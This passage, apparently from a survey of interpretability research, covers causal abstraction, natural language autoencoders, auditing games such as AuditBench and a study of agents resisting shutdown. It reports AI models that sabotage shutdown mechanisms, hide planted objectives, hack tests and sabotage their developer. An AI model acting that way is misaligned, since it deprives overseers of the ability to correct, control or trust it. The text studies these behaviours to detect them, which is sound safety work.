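| Local surrogates such as LIME | An input variable that causes an output variable | Everything in between |

The entry for steering affects how we should interpret the web-agent results. A steering vector can push activations into a state that no input would produce. It might even work by changing activations that are identical for every input, so swapping them between inputs would have no effect. Geiger and colleagues conclude that successful steering may show how to control a network's reasoning without showing how the network reasons.

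A causal model could also supply the common hypothesis that the web-agent study lacked. Let $P$ stand for whether the page has a search box, and suppose the agent types into the box if $P$ is true and clicks a link otherwise. An investigator could take a base page with a search box and a source page without one. Replacing the network's value of $P$ on the base page with its value on the source page should make the agent click a link even though the box is there. A probe's direction, a sparse autoencoder feature and a layer found by patching would be three proposals for where the network holds $P$, and the investigator could score each with the same set of swaps.

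This covers only one step. The swap changes the action, which changes the next page, and the causal model cannot predict that page unless it also models the website.

### Maps that can match anything

If every proposal for $P$ got a low score, the investigator might suspect that the network represents $P$ in a more complicated way and try a more flexible map than a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this can make the test worthless. If the map can be as complicated as we like, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task, under five conditions:

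1. The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts and digital images do.
2. Every layer preserves enough information to distinguish any two inputs.
3. In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to accommodate the algorithm's steps.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

The adding network shows roughly why. The second condition lets a map recover $a$, $b$ and $c$ from any layer's activations. The map can then add $a$ and $b$ itself and label the result $S$. After a swap, the correct output is 12. The third condition guarantees that some activations make the rest of the network output 12, so the map can translate the swapped values into those activations. The network passes every test even if it never adds $a$ and $b$, because the map has done the addition.

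The proof shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also checked whether training would find one. They trained a small network on a version of the equality task that represents shapes as vectors, and compared rotations with a flexible, reversible neural network as the map. With rotations, two algorithms fitted much less well at the third layer than at earlier ones, which seems to show where the network uses their variables. With flexible maps, the fit was nearly perfect at every layer, so this difference disappeared. Flexible maps also reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights. For a third algorithm, whose intermediate variable is a copy of the first vector, accuracy stayed at about 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the maps they trained.

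A second experiment used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million weights. In a typical sentence, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply the name "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order in which the two names appear. Flexible maps matched the algorithm perfectly to models of every size with random weights, and less accurately to the two smallest trained models, which never learn the task. The largest model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map fitted almost perfectly from the start of training.

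Researchers usually respond by allowing only maps that reflect an assumption about how networks represent information. If concepts correspond to directions, rotations are enough. In the Pythia experiment, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the largest model's ability rose. But the maps were sometimes more accurate than the model on the task, so even a linear map may supply part of the answer.

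The restriction also makes the argument circular if the goal is to learn from causal abstraction how networks represent information. Geiger and colleagues don't want to build linearity into the theory, because it might rule out real structure. They would treat each way of dividing up the activations as a hypothesis that experiments can refute. But the theorem shows that experiments can refute little when the map is unrestricted. Sutter and colleagues recommend using linear maps where there is reason to think the concept is linear, and otherwise examining how much each increase in the map's complexity improves accuracy.

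Two checks reduce the danger. Investigators can test a map on inputs that were not in its training data. When Sutter and colleagues tested flexible maps on new names, accuracy was low, so at least those maps had memorised details of the training sentences. Investigators can also fit the same kind of map to networks with random weights, as in the significance test for probes, and count only how much better the map does on the trained network. Neither check shows that the explanation is unique, since two rival algorithms can pass the same swap tests, as they did in the XOR network.

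### Training a model to describe activations

A causal model also requires someone to think of the right variables. Natural language has no fixed list of variables, and researchers already use it to report the results of every other method. However, a person usually has to translate those results into words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that earlier tools "don't speak for themselves", since a trained researcher has to interpret their output. Several groups have therefore trained language models to do this.

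The simplest approach is to replace a word in an ordinary language model's prompt with an activation and ask the model what the activation means. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that this works to some extent, but that further training helps a great deal. In LatentQA, researchers take activations from a model that has read a known text, such as instructions to play a certain character, and train a second model to answer questions about that text from the activations alone. Karvonen and colleagues call such models activation oracles, and found that they answer better if they are first trained to reconstruct the surrounding text.

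These methods need training examples with known answers. Researchers know what instructions a model was given, but not what it has inferred from them or what it is about to do. An oracle can therefore be trained on questions about the instructions, but its answers about the model's inferences and upcoming actions depend on how well it generalises from that training.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid the need for answers by training two copies of the target model together. One, the verbaliser, receives an activation $h$ and writes a short description $z$ of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces an estimate $\hat{h}$ of the activation. Training rewards descriptions that make the estimate accurate. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

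$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The two models first learn from summaries of the text that the target model was reading, which brings them to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

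The design resembles a sparse autoencoder with a paragraph of text in place of the list of active features. But a description can score well without being true, or even readable. A penalty for drifting too far from ordinary language helps keep the description readable, but researchers have to test separately whether it is true.

### How accurate are the descriptions?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worried that the two models might develop a private code, so they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the text's ordinary meaning.

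They also tested whether the descriptions contained information that the activations should hold. Scores on five such tests rose during training for three of Anthropic's Claude models, though some gains were very small. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, went from 83% to 86% on a classification test. A model that read the original input would probably do well on all five tests, so a high score shows that the information reached the description, but not that the target model uses it.

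Many specific claims in the descriptions were false. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description mentioned a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that did not appear in the passage. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring words. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. On average, deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors.

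These checks work because anyone can compare the description with the passage. There is no such text for checking claims about what a model believes or intends, so the researchers tested some of these claims by changing the model's activations. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", and the description of its activations at the line break referred to a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description and changed related words to match. They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activations. About half of the time, the model ended the couplet on the new rhyme instead of "rabbit", though some of the lines made little sense.

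In another experiment, a user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the model nearly always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one position produced odd answers more often than adding a random vector did. This is stronger evidence than the rhyme experiment because the edit does not mention the word the model then outputs. Both interventions are still steering and have the limits described above.

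A more accurate reconstruction does not guarantee a more useful description. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether descriptions reveal a model's hidden knowledge, show that a hint misled it, or expose something it made up. All the scores improved early in training, but long training lowered some of them. Bazzani and Mossing also reduced the number of false claims in the descriptions and extended the method to use several layers and positions at once.

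One reason for the gap may be that a description can contain enough clues for the reconstructor to find the right activation without explaining what that activation does in the network. This is the objection in the title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026). Similarly, a library shelf mark lets a librarian find the right book without indicating what the book argues.

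### What a fluent sentence leaves out

The sentence "The agent is looking for the coin" could summarise a probe that reads the coin's position, an attribution map that highlights the coin, a patching experiment in which removing the coin changed the next move, or a verbaliser's paragraph, in which the coin may be a plausible detail that the verbaliser added. If all four findings are summarised this way, they look like four confirmations of one claim. A reader cannot see that they answer different questions, or that all four might come from levels where the coin is next to the end wall.

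A verbaliser also brings its own knowledge to the task. Davies and Khakzar regard a language model trained to caption images from an image network's activations as an extremely powerful probe. The usual worry about powerful probes is that they learn the task themselves instead of revealing what the network has learned. Sutter and colleagues found the same problem with flexible maps. If the activations contain the words of a prompt, a verbaliser can infer what a sensible model would probably conclude from them and report this as the target model's conclusion. The risk is greatest when the verbaliser starts as a copy of the target, because its guesses will then tend to be good.

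One safeguard is to restrict the describing model's input. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* presents Predictive Concept Decoders, in which an encoder reduces the activations to a short list of concepts and a separate decoder answers questions from that list alone. People can inspect the list and check whether it supports the answer, although the decoder can still draw its own inferences from the concepts. The post suggests that logical formulas could replace the list, which would preserve how the concepts combine.

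Another safeguard uses the swaps from causal abstraction. *CAuSE* (2025), a method for writing explanations of classifiers that take several types of input, trains a second model to imitate the classifier, penalising any difference between their output probabilities after matching swaps. This ties the second model to the classifier's internal workings more closely than agreement on ordinary inputs would.

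Investigators can also write sentences that state the intervention, the cases and the result. For example, they could write "Replacing these activations with ones from a frame without a coin leaves the agent running right in 95 of 100 levels" instead of "the agent ignores the coin". The longer version is clumsier, but another researcher could repeat the experiment it describes, or translate it into a causal model and compare it with a finding from a different method.

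### Concepts without words

Even a careful description could fail if human languages have no word for what the network represents. Training rewards a network for predicting text or choosing good actions, so the network may group situations in ways that people never needed to name. If the CoinRun agent had a single direction for a coin beside a wall, calling it a coin detector or a wall detector would mislead readers about levels where the coin is elsewhere.

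A word can also mislead by being too narrow. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo about a bird trained to peck at anything red. If we say that it pecked because the target was crimson, we describe the target's color correctly but wrongly imply that the bird would have ignored a scarlet one.

It is hard to tell how common such concepts are. A score of 0.6 to 0.8 means the text fails to convey 20% to 40% of the variation in the activations. Some of this variation may be impossible to put into words, but some may be lost because the descriptions are short and the training is imperfect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention difficulty in verbalising as only one possible reason for the small gains on some of their tests. The 21 Sokoban channels that Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret might also have no simple meaning, or one that nobody has found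 yet.

People can invent words for new concepts or describe them with existing ones. Researchers coined "path channel" and "plan-extension kernel" to name parts of the Sokoban network, while "a coin with a wall directly to its right" is ordinary English. The lack of a word is therefore often temporary, provided that somebody discovers the concept by other means. It is a bigger problem for automatic descriptions, since a model trained on human writing will tend to use the nearest familiar phrase. It is also a bigger problem for quantities that vary along several dimensions at once, where an equation would be more exact than any sentence of reasonable length.

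An investigator can check whether a familiar word fits a network's concept by looking for cases where one might apply without the other. For the supposed coin detector, these are frames with a coin but no wall, and frames with a wall but no coin. If the direction is active only when both are present, the investigator should replace "coin" with a longer description that includes the wall.

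## Do investigators find more when they have more methods?

Looking for cases where a word appears without a concept, or the concept without the word, tests one explanation at a time. It doesn't show whether investigators with more methods find the right answer more often. To measure that, researchers need to know the right answer in advance, so they have run auditing games, in which they train unusual behaviours into language models and ask investigators who don't know what the behaviours are to find them.

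### Four teams and one hidden objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to produce answers that a reward model would score highly, even where people would not want them. Reward models are networks that score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters, and they make systematic mistakes. The researchers planted the objective by fine-tuning the language model partly on invented documents about such mistakes. Four teams then searched for anything concerning in the model.

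Three of the teams could examine the model's weights and search its training data, while the fourth could only exchange messages with it. The first three found the objective using sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and the training data, and the fourth did not find it. This suggests that wider access helps, but it doesn't show which method mattered, because the successful teams all had both the weights and the data. With only four teams, differences in skill could also explain the result, and no team can repeat the exercise once it knows the answer.

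Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, avoids the last problem by replacing the teams with a language-model agent, which can start afresh as often as the researchers like. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools in a single investigation. In one run, it used an interpretability tool to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by chatting with the model.

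The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. Anthropic concluded that the interpretability tools and the data search were both key to winning. The agent's main weakness was that it fixated on early hypotheses, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Pooling added no new method. If runs succeed independently, the chance that at least one of four is right is already

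$$1 - 0.87^4 \approx 0.43$$

so several fresh starts could account for the whole gain, provided that the pooling step recognises the right answer. The researchers had also used this same game while developing the agent, so the rates may be too high for other models.

### Fifty-six models and thirteen configurations

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test, *AuditBench*, by planting 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open language model from Meta. Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations. Others depend on context. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treats everyone else normally, and another slightly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

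There are 56 models, four for each behaviour. Two of the four learned the behaviour from fictional documents that describe it, and the other two from conversations that demonstrate it. The researchers also trained every model not to admit to its behaviour, and they trained one model in each pair more strongly than the other.

The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one other tool. At the end of each run it named up to 10 candidate behaviours, and another language model checked whether any matched the planted one. Each configuration ran 16 times on every target. Allowing 10 guesses makes the test lenient, since a run counts as a success even if nine guesses are wrong.

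Four of the tools need no access to activations. With prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the target's answer. User sampling makes the target write the user's next message, and text completion makes it continue a text outside any conversation. The fourth tool supplies summaries of conversations held by Petri, an automated auditor that tries many prepared scenarios. The researchers also built automated versions of prefilling, user sampling and text completion, in which a second model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts and returns all the results at once. The other five tools, which do need access to activations, are sparse autoencoder features, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and an activation oracle, which describes activations in words.

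| What the investigator had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Automated user sampling | 53.2% |
| Automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion by hand | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The type of target mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over the configurations, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against admitting it. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training. Automated text completion reached 86.6% on the easier group, probably because a model that learned a behaviour from documents tends to reveal it when continuing a document. On the harder group, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than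 chat alone, and the best beat chat by only 2.1 percentage points.

The five tools that use activations show the same pattern:

| How the target learned the behaviour | Training against admissions | Average change from adding a tool that uses activations |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Demonstrations | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

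Some effects were large but don't show in these averages. One planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation when a conversation turned to specific legislation. On an easier target, the investigator found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with the activation oracle. The autoencoder's features concerned AI governance and regulation, which gave the investigator a subject to ask about. But automated prefilling and automated text completion each succeeded in 15 runs without access to activations.

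### Why accurate evidence went unused

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the investigator. In one test, a language model that knew the planted behaviour judged whether the tool's output pointed towards it. Tools that did well here often failed to improve the investigator's results, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

Part of the gap exists because the investigator never used text completion in two thirds of the runs where it had the tool without automation. It did use prefilling, but often with words the target would probably have written anyway. Automation helps because the second model writes many different prompts for the investigator.

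Some tools also led investigators away from methods that were working. Investigators that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of them used their questions to check ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Steering towards honesty often made models admit to faults they did not have. On the easiest targets, the summaries lowered the success rate by 5 points, and honesty steering lowered it by 11.

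In other runs the investigator saw the right evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Another target became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but the investigator misread it as sycophancy. The judge in the separate tests had an easier job because it already knew the answer and only had to recognise evidence for it.

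The study's design also put some of the internal methods at a disadvantage. The sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the oracle always returned results for the same 50 general prompts, so the investigator could not apply them to a suspicious reply it had just received. A preference that appears only when the user works at Anthropic may leave little trace on such prompts, and no tool that uses activations helped find it. With automated user sampling, the target wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator found the preference in 15 of 16 runs on one target and 14 of 16 on another. The study therefore compares particular versions of the tools, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that how researchers package a tool will matter less as investigating agents improve.

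### What AuditBench shows about combination

AuditBench tested no configuration that combined several of the added tools, so it cannot show whether, for example, an investigator with both an activation oracle and automated text completion would beat one with text completion alone. When an investigator that could already chat got one more method, it usually did slightly worse on the hardest targets.

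The Petri summaries are the clearest evidence that methods can both complement and interfere with each other. For the behaviour of agreeing with users who are wrong, the summaries raised the number of successful runs from 17 to 41 out of 64. For a behaviour concerning animal welfare, they lowered it from 60 to 37. Across both behaviours, investigators succeeded in 77 of 128 runs with chat alone and 78 with chat and the summaries. Using whichever option worked better for each behaviour would have given 101 successes, but investigators would need to know the behaviour already to choose correctly. Running separate investigations with different tools and pooling the results might capture some of this gain, because no investigator would neglect one method for another.

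Which methods work best also depends on the behaviour being investigated. Black-box methods did best in AuditBench, but Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier game, run by Taylor and colleagues in 2025, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gives Petri different resources, including a codebase, and has it audit coding agents for harmful compliance, reward hacking and sycophancy. The paper reports that the resources given to an automated auditor can affect the behaviour it elicits.

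### Why Gemini avoided being shut down

Investigators also have to explain behaviours that nobody planted. Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reported in 2025 that some language-model agents sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers tried to find out why.

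The agent works in a computer terminal and runs a command to get each of several maths problems. The third time it does so, a message warns that running the command again will shut the machine down. The agent has not yet submitted its answers, so allowing the shutdown means failing the task. It might resist because it values its own survival, or because the instructions do not say which demand comes first and it treats the maths as its main job.

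The researchers began by reading the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote before it acted. When it had been told in advance to allow a shutdown and still did not comply, it always wrote that it needed to finish the task or save its progress. In 89% of these cases it also wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. Written reasoning can be unfaithful, so the researchers then changed the situation and ran 1,000 episodes of each version:

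| Version | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

A drive to survive should have caused the most resistance in the fourth version, and that resistance should not have disappeared in the fifth. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, in over 500 episodes each. Google DeepMind concluded that unclear instructions explain the behaviour here, though a mild preference for survival remains possible.

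Compliance meant running the command immediately, so an agent that looked through some files first counted as resisting. The clearer instructions also told the agent to keep running the command, because it had sometimes tried to comply by doing nothing. Part of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore have happened because the agent better understood how to comply.

The result also doesn't hold for every model and every wording. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, several of which sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 67% of trials when told to allow it even if this interfered with the task, and in 2% when told that this instruction took priority over any other. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* adds that most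 results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own version of the test and confirmed that they worked less well than its own prompts.

A commenter on the post offered a third explanation, that an agent may work out that avoiding shutdown helps with whatever task it has, and stop resisting only because an explicit instruction takes priority over that reasoning. This also predicts every row of the table, since an agent that has finished its task no longer has a reason to resist. The researchers replied that a goal taken from a prompt is much less worrying than one the model carries across situations, because users can add a rule that overrides it. The commenter thought a model would be about as dangerous if it rediscovered the value of avoiding shutdown in every new task. The experiments are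 evidence against survival being a goal in itself, but they can't settle how dangerous this rediscovery would be.

### Simple methods first, or deeper tools?

The shutdown study used no probes, patching or circuits. Applying them to a model as large as Gemini 2.5 Pro would have taken a lot of resources, and the researchers stopped once they had an answer from reading and prompting. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), they present this as a general policy of starting with the simplest method that might work and adding complexity only when it fails.

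They came to this view partly because sparse autoencoders, on which they had spent much of 2024, disappointed them. They had measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations, but found it hard to say what a better score was useful for. They learned more from trying practical tasks. For example, they had predicted that probes built on autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, and this mostly proved false. They still recommend autoencoders for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

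In another of their examples, Anthropic's tests initially found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers there subtracted a steering vector that represented this recognition, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not improve on it.

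The policy is about the order in which to try methods, and it allows combining them. Google DeepMind considers all methods flawed, whether or not they look inside the network, and says rigour comes from trying to refute hypotheses and weighing evidence from several sources. In a companion post, it proposes using such evidence to decide whether a model was scheming or confused in a single incident, such as when it adds a security flaw to important code. This is a narrower aim than proving that a model is safe.

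Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argues for deeper tools in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, also from December 2025. He compares simple methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and deeper ones to using a debugger, which shows at once how many of the programmer's assumptions were wrong. He expects deep understanding to matter most when behaviour alone can't show which hypothesis is right, as with a scheming model. He also expects it to carry over better to future systems, because a fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning.

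Gao points to progress on small models. A well-known circuit from 2022 needed over two dozen attention heads to explain one simple behaviour, while his team can explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen much smaller parts. The newer circuits come from models that the team trained to be easy to read. He also admits that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding. One reply was that a full human understanding of a large model is impossible, because it contains too much detail and some of its parts compensate when an investigator removes others. On the other side, a commenter argued that simple methods are limited, since using their signals to correct models encourages models that hide the signals.

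Other critics object to tying research to practical tasks at all. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that the most important discoveries come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their discoveries would be used. The team accepts that some researchers should work this way but thinks that too many already do.

There is a strong case for trying simple methods first in a particular investigation. They take little effort, and in the shutdown case a few prompt changes separated the two main explanations, because the explanations predicted different actions in situations that were easy to create. When explanations can't be tested this easily, simple methods can fall short. On AuditBench's hardest targets, neither simple prompting methods nor current tools for reading activations added much to ordinary chat. This gives some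 researchers a reason to build better tools now, but it isn't evidence that the tools Gao has in mind would succeed.

### Do planted behaviours resemble learned ones?

Investigators can check their findings against a planted behaviour, but such a behaviour may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues showing that this kind of narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's representations. A tendency that develops over the whole of training could be spread much more widely. The large differences between AuditBench's targets also make it risky to predict success on a model with yet another training history. Google DeepMind also uses specially constructed models, but asks projects that rely on them for stronger reasons to think the findings will apply to other models.

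Investigators' success also depends on whether a model conceals its behavior. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person work with an automated auditor on five models. They identified all three that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. Including harmless models is a strength because it tests for false alarms, which AuditBench's scoring ignores. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they did.

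An error in AuditBench's training data created a small, unplanned test by making some of the models add an invented user reply to the end of their own answers. The researchers discovered this only afterwards, when they had a language model search the investigators' transcripts for unexpected behaviour. The behaviour appeared in about 20% of the transcripts they sampled. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

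Auditors do find learned behaviours in real models. One of Anthropic's agents, which found 7 of 10 planted behaviours in tests, also drew attention to a "spiritual bliss" state that conversations with Claude 4 models tended to drift into. But nobody knows how many behaviours the auditor missed in a real model, so we can't calculate a success rate to compare with the 7 in 10.

A compromise is to plant a flaw in the training instead of planting the behaviour itself. Langosco and colleagues did this by keeping the coin in the same place in the CoinRun training levels. They knew about the flaw and could predict where the agent might fail, but they had to test the agent to find out what it had learned.

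## How can a set of partial explanations mislead, and how can that be prevented?

Most agents have no planted flaw, so investigators don't know in advance which situations to test. They have to piece together an account from partial findings, and the account can be wrong even if every finding is correct. They may combine answers to different questions, average conflicting results, report only the convenient ones, build long chains of uncertain steps, or count the same finding several times.

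### Joining answers to different questions

Suppose an investigator finds that, on ordinary CoinRun levels, a coin on the screen raises the value function's estimate and the policy moves the agent towards the coin. Neither fact shows that the coin affects the policy, because the first concerns only the critic and the second would also hold for a policy that ignores coins and always runs right. Together, though, they could lead the investigator to conclude, without enough evidence, that the agent moves right because it values the coin.

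Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, warns that the word "explanation" invites such mistakes because it covers several different requests. People may ask about one output or about general behaviour, and about the system's mechanism or its dealings with people. The examples in this table apply the resulting four kinds to a web agent that shops for its user:

| Yao's term | What people want | Example |
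|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | The mechanism behind one output | Which part of the network made the agent click the wrong link? |
| Expectation | A reliable generalisation about the system | On what kinds of page does the agent name missing buttons? |
| Explication | An output that a person can understand | Why did the agent recommend this car? |
| Role | A justification for using the system | Why does the company let an agent make purchases? |

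Yao judges an explanation by the change it should help someone make. A developer who wants to correct the wrong click needs a component to adjust, while a shopper who wants a cheaper car needs to know what to ask for instead. An explanation can also be easier to understand but less accurate. Physics teachers begin with Newton's laws, for example, which are easier to grasp than relativity but describe the world less accurately. An explanation for the shopper may be simplified in the same way, and a developer who adds it to a circuit study will mistake the simplification for part of the mechanism.

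### Averaging results that conflict

When methods disagree, averaging their scores looks like a fair compromise. The marginal and conditional Shapley scores for a model with a copied feature were $(1, 0)$ and $(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2})$. Their average is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1, 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2}\right) = \left(\tfrac{3}{4}, \tfrac{1}{4}\right)$$

This is wrong as a description of what the model uses, because the model never uses the second feature. It is also wrong as a measure of how informative each feature is, because either feature alone is enough to predict the output. Changing the weights doesn't help. If the marginal scores have weight $w$, the result is $\left(\tfrac{1+w}{2}, \tfrac{1-w}{2}\right)$, which is correct for one of these two purposes only when $w$ is 1 or 0, and that means ignoring the other method.

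Some averages make sense. Two runs of KernelSHAP on the same input estimate the same quantity with random errors, so their average is usually closer to the true value. In the jumping example, adding each feature to the baseline gave the scores $(0, 0)$, and resetting each feature to the baseline gave $(1, 1)$. Their average, $(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2})$, is the Shapley score, which for two features is defined as this average. An average of conflicting scores is useful only if it has a definition like this and that definition fits the target question.

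Several research groups have nevertheless tried to produce a consensus. Elangovan and Ting cite three frameworks for doing this, from 2023 and 2025, which either weight the scores of several attribution methods or train for agreement between them. They object that these frameworks treat dependence on the method as a nuisance to remove, when it is a fact about the model that users should know before they deploy it. A consensus score could still reduce random error among methods that estimate the same thing. But, as with the regions that GRANITE selects, agreement is not evidence of faithfulness if the procedure was designed to produce it. Training a network until its explanations agree also produces a different network, so it does not help someone understand an existing agent.

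### Reporting only the convenient result

Having many methods also gives an investigator more chances to find something that isn't there. Suppose an agent has no preference for coins, and an investigator looks for one with 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false-positive rate. The chance of at least one false finding is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

Applying four methods to five layers takes 20 tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. The tests would probably share some errors, which would make the chance lower than 64%, but nobody would know by how much. If the investigator reports only the positive test, readers will believe that the chance of an error was 5%.

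One remedy is to require stronger evidence from each test. Lowering the threshold from 5% to 0.25% reduces the chance of a false finding in 20 tests to about 5%. This can take much more work. For example, the significance test that uses comparison networks would need at least 399 of them instead of about 20.

Even with a stricter threshold, a developer can still select among correct results. In the chest X-ray experiment by Elangovan and Ting, the stability of InceptionV3's attribution maps depended on the disease as well as the method. For images of COVID-19, the overlap between maps from before and after the last phase of training was 0.720 with LayerCAM but 0.404 with Grad-CAM++. For lung opacity, the overlaps were 0.767 and 0.725, respectively. A developer could therefore make the explanations look stable by choosing both the method and the disease.

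Barez and colleagues find similar habits in research on the internals of neural networks. Studies often present selected examples or behaviours on which a method works well, and may leave out its failures and the share of cases it covers. Investigators can guard against this by choosing the methods, layers and test cases before they see any results, then reporting the results for all of them.

### Long chains and repeated findings

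Findings can support a conclusion separately, or they can form a chain in which each depends on the one before. Adding separate evidence usually makes the conclusion more secure, but adding a link to a chain makes it less secure. To explain a failure by a language-model agent, an investigator might identify the decisive step, find the layer responsible, name a feature in that layer, and then infer what the feature does. If each of these four results is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all four are right only

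$$0.9^4 \approx 0.66$$

of the time. If the errors are not independent, the figure may be anywhere from 60%, when no two errors ever occur together, to 90%, when they always do.

The first link may be much less reliable than 90%. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, the best language model identified the mistaken step in 52% of short runs. Replacing the first 90% with 52% lowers the chance that the whole chain is right to about 38%.

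Sparse autoencoders can add an easily overlooked link to the chain of inference. Barez and colleagues point out that an autoencoder may reproduce a network's activations accurately but compute them differently from the network, so a circuit made of its features may not exist in the network. An investigator can shorten the chain by testing its final conclusion on the original agent, for example by checking whether removing the named feature prevents the failure. This test can also reveal errors in the earlier links, though not all of them, because faulty reasoning occasionally leads to a correct prediction.

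The opposite mistake is to treat one finding as several. Suppose a probe indicates that an agent tracks the coin. The investigator uses the probe's output as a split in a decision tree, makes it a variable in a causal model, and describes it in a sentence. All three rest on the same probe result, but a reader may count them as separate pieces of evidence. In the earlier example of a test that is right 80% of the time, counting one positive result three times would give the hypothesis a probability of 0.88 instead of 0.31.

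A later experiment can add evidence even if it starts from an earlier finding. Barez and colleagues describe an automated auditor that could probe a model's activations for information about gender, turn the probe into a steering vector, and test whether the model uses that direction. The vector comes from the probe, but the model's response to it is a new measurement. To distinguish new evidence from a translation of an earlier finding, investigators can record which runs, activations and labels each finding came from, and keep that record with the finding when they translate it.

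### How partial understanding creates false confidence

Even if an investigator avoids these mistakes, the findings may leave out the part of the network that matters most. Barez and colleagues call the resulting false confidence perhaps the most insidious risk of studying a network's internals. They imagine investigators who analyse 30% of a model's computations and find no circuit for deception, though one could be in the remaining 70%. In another example, a safety team examines the 1,000 autoencoder features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds that none of them contributes to deception, and concludes that the model has become safer. But a feature outside that set, with a harmless-sounding description, might still contribute.

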